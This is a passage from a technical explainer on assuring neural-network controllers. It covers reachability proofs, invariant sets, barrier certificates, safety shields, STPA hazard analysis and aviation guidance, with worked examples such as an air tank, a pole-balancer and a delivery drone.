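A proof also depends on how the model represents the plant and its users. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the command as changing continuously and found a run in which the same network failed. Both results can be right because they describe different closed loops. An engineer would need to know which loop matches the hardware.

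In another problem, a neural network advises a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second stayed safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration among those the advice allowed. Both tools found a violation if the pilot always chose the worst one. A safety case that cited only the first result would rely on the assumption that pilots always choose the middle acceleration.

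### Sets that the plant never leaves

An invariant set can extend a proof from a few seconds to unlimited time. A plant inside such a set never leaves it, so the plant is safe if the set contains all the starting states and no harmful ones.

When k is 1.8, the air tank follows e(t+1) = −0.8·e(t) − 1.8·d(t). If the deviation e is at most E bar and the sensor error d is at most 0.15 bar, the next deviation is at most 0.8E + 0.27 bar, which stays within E only if E is at least 1.35. The tank's limit is 1 bar, so no range of this kind can prove it safe, and well-timed errors can push the pressure past the limit. If the sensor error is at most 0.1 bar, E can be 0.9, so a tank that starts within 0.9 bar of its target stays within that range indefinitely.

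Wang and colleagues automated this reasoning for neural networks in the 2019 study in which they attacked a pole-balancing controller. Their algorithm starts with a range of sensor readings and uses verification software to bound the network's commands over that range. It then uses a model of the plant to bound the readings that those commands could produce. If the new readings lie inside the original range, the algorithm has found an invariant set. If not, it enlarges the range and repeats the check until it finds an invariant set or the range exceeds a safety limit.

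The controller had 16 neurons in each hidden layer and had to keep the pole within about 0.7 degrees of its target. The algorithm proved that the controller could do this with errors of up to about 0.07 degrees in the angle reading, 5.3 times the error that a method based on the Lipschitz constant could handle. The algorithm also works on a controller that rounds its commands to fixed levels and therefore has no Lipschitz constant.

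Wang and colleagues then compared random errors with an attack, using a simplified linear model of the pole. With random errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole stayed within about 0.07 degrees of its target for a million steps. The attack used errors of the same maximum size but timed them to match the closed loop's natural oscillation, like pushes on a swing. It moved the pole about 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds.

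If the permitted deviation had been 0.2 degrees, a million random steps would have revealed no problem with an unsafe controller. Together, the attack and the proof show that the worst deviation under such errors lies between about 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, and random simulation alone gave neither figure.

Long simulations can still be useful. Wang and colleagues found that many trained policies earned a perfect reward in the training environment but became unstable when the simulation ran longer.

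### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Engineers can also prove that errors in the closed loop die away by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If these properties hold throughout a region that the plant doesn't leave, errors there die away (under mild technical conditions). For the plant without a delay, x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step multiplies it by 0.04.

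A barrier certificate is a function B that proves the plant avoids harmful states. B must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every harmful state, and no step may take the plant from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive. For the air tank with a sensor error of at most 0.1 bar, B(e) = |e| − 0.9 meets these conditions if the tank starts within 0.9 bar of its target.

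A closed loop can be stable and still unsafe, as with the robot arm that overshot its target by 0.2 and broke a glass panel. The loop has a Lyapunov function because the error shrinks at every step, but it can't have a barrier certificate for the glass because the arm goes through it.

For complicated plants, researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate, then check the conditions with verification software. The 2025 competition included certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combined the certificate, the policy and the plant in one network of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tools had to check every state in a bounded space, whereas many other problems involve only small changes to a given input.

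Another set of problems concerned the stability of a simulated drone. The problems' designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the tools had only ReLU neurons to analyse. A proof about this closed loop applies to the imitation, so a safety case for the drone would also need a limit on how far the network's predictions can differ from the drone's motion.

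### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks the policy's actions during operation and blocks those that are too risky, so engineers don't have to prove that every action the network might choose is safe.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a model that lists the plant's possible states and the probability of moving between them. The risk of taking action a in state s, over the next h steps, is

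risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and P is the probability of reaching it. The last term is the chance of a safety violation from s′ if the controller takes the safest available action at every later step.

The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. States fall into four categories:

- Safe: every action is below the threshold.
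- Critical: some actions are below it and others are above.
- Dangerous: every action is above it, so the shield permits only the least risky one.
- Unsafe: a violation has already happened.

The threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole mission, because the calculation assumes the controller acts as safely as possible after the current step. In one experiment, Rieder and colleagues set the threshold at 7.5%. At that setting, the shield could permit an action with a 5% risk at each of 20 steps, which would add up to a 64% chance of a violation. A threshold of zero avoids this problem if the model is right, and the team used zero in its motorway and aircraft-taxiing tests.

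Rieder and colleagues' main contribution is a way to explain the shield's decisions. The shield for a three-lane motorway was a table with 232,216 entries, far too many for a person to read. They replaced the table with a hierarchy of decision trees, which classify a state through a series of simple tests.

Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the driver asks why it may not keep its speed. The top tree shows that the state is critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree shows that below 5 metres the car may only brake. A third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would get so close that even braking could not prevent a collision.

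For the motorway shield, the top tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45, compared with 555 for a single tree. The top tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does. The trees therefore explain the rule that blocks actions, whereas SHAP values for the policy explain only how its output differs from an average. The trees don't explain why the policy prefers one permitted action to another. Rieder and colleagues judged the explanations by tree size and left tests with users to future work.

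A shield depends on an accurate model and accurate sensor readings. If the brakes take longer to respond than the model assumes, the shield will permit speeds from which the car can't stop in time. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the shield may apply the rule for a different state. Conrad and colleagues also found that overriding the actions of a policy with memory can make later collisions more likely.

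### Finding missing hazards

A proof or a shield covers only the hazards in its specification. For example, an aircraft can satisfy a safety property that omits mountains and still fly into a mountain.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such omissions. Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system, not just from broken parts. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could cause them. For each control action, they then ask whether it could create a hazard if the controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or late, or applies it for too short or too long a time. Finally, they work out why these failures might happen and write requirements to prevent them.

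*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hazard analysis method STPA to learned policies. Analysts can examine the planning and steering parts of a conventional controller one by one, but a neural network has no such separate parts. The team therefore divides the mission into phases and tests the policy in each, with disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow actuators. Engineers use the failures to change the training or to restrict where the controller may operate.

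In the example, a simulated delivery drone had to fly around a tree. The team listed coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, then ran the policy 20 times under each test condition.

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence is weak. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%. They also report that, even without wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree in runs that counted as successes. The success rate therefore did not measure whether the drone met the team's safety requirement.

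An earlier presentation of the project, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), lists the minimum separation as maintained in the test without wind, but a reviewer would have to ask for the flight data to check this. It also reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. This is a large improvement, but checking the safety requirement also takes the distance to the tree.

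The method can't guarantee that analysts will find every way an accident could happen, and it relies on experts to divide up the mission. It also takes time. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an STPA specialist and two experts in reinforcement learning met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete two analyses. One examined a learned controller for insulin injections. They did not consider how patients or hospitals would use the controller, because the technology was still at the research stage. A safety case for a finished product would need a further analysis of that use.

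### Where sweeps, gradients and attributions fit

Sweeps, gradients and attributions can make all this work faster and better targeted. Their most direct use is to refute a claim about the policy's response, because one counterexample is enough and anyone can check it by repeating the calculation. Similarly, when tools disagree, VNN-COMP's organisers require a tool that reports a violation to supply an input that produces it.

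A quick search for failures can also save the effort of attempting an impossible proof. CORA simulates random runs before it tries to verify a closed loop, and a suspicious sweep or gradient can suggest where to start those runs. But refuting a safety claim requires a run that reaches a harmful state from a permitted start, because the plant may never reach the state where the policy gave a strange output.

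Gradients can also help with the proof. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verifier, ReluVal, that uses them to decide how to split the input region. Wang and colleagues use the gradient at the target as a linear approximation of the policy, then bound the difference between this approximation and the network. A misleading gradient can make either proof slower or weaker, but it can't cause either method to prove a false claim, because sound bounds cover every input in the region.

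An engineer can also use this analysis to set sensor requirements. In the air tank where k is 1.8, the pressure is certain to stay within 1 bar of its target if 0.8 + 1.8d is at most 1, so the sensor error d must be no more than 0.11 bar. The engineer can calculate k from the policy's gradient and the size of the tank. If the policy is nonlinear, this gives only a first estimate, and the final requirement needs a proved bound on the policy's response over the whole range of pressures.

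Attributions are most useful for suggesting what to test. Senczyszyn and colleagues include interpretability methods among their steps for finding critical decisions. For example, SHAP might show that a compressor policy relies heavily on the demand forecast during start-up. The engineer could then add a failed forecast at start-up to the list of hazards and simulate it. The safety case would cite the results of those runs and use the SHAP plot to explain why the team chose them.

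### Robustness and explainability in current guidance

Aviation companies already expect to need formal evidence for neural networks. Collins Aerospace contributed problems to the verification competition VNN-COMP that involve networks estimating how much longer an aircraft component will last. In the competition's 2025 report, the company writes that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to be approved, and that assessing robustness is a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

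One property requires the estimate to move in the right direction as certain inputs change. A proof of this property covers every input in a region around a chosen point, not just the inputs that a sweep tests along a line.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning has separate objectives for verifying that a trained model is stable and robust and for explaining its results to engineers and users. Meeting the explainability objectives doesn't meet the robustness ones. That edition left reinforcement learning for later, so it doesn't settle what evidence a learned controller needs.

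ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on assurance arguments, which serve much the same purpose as a safety case.
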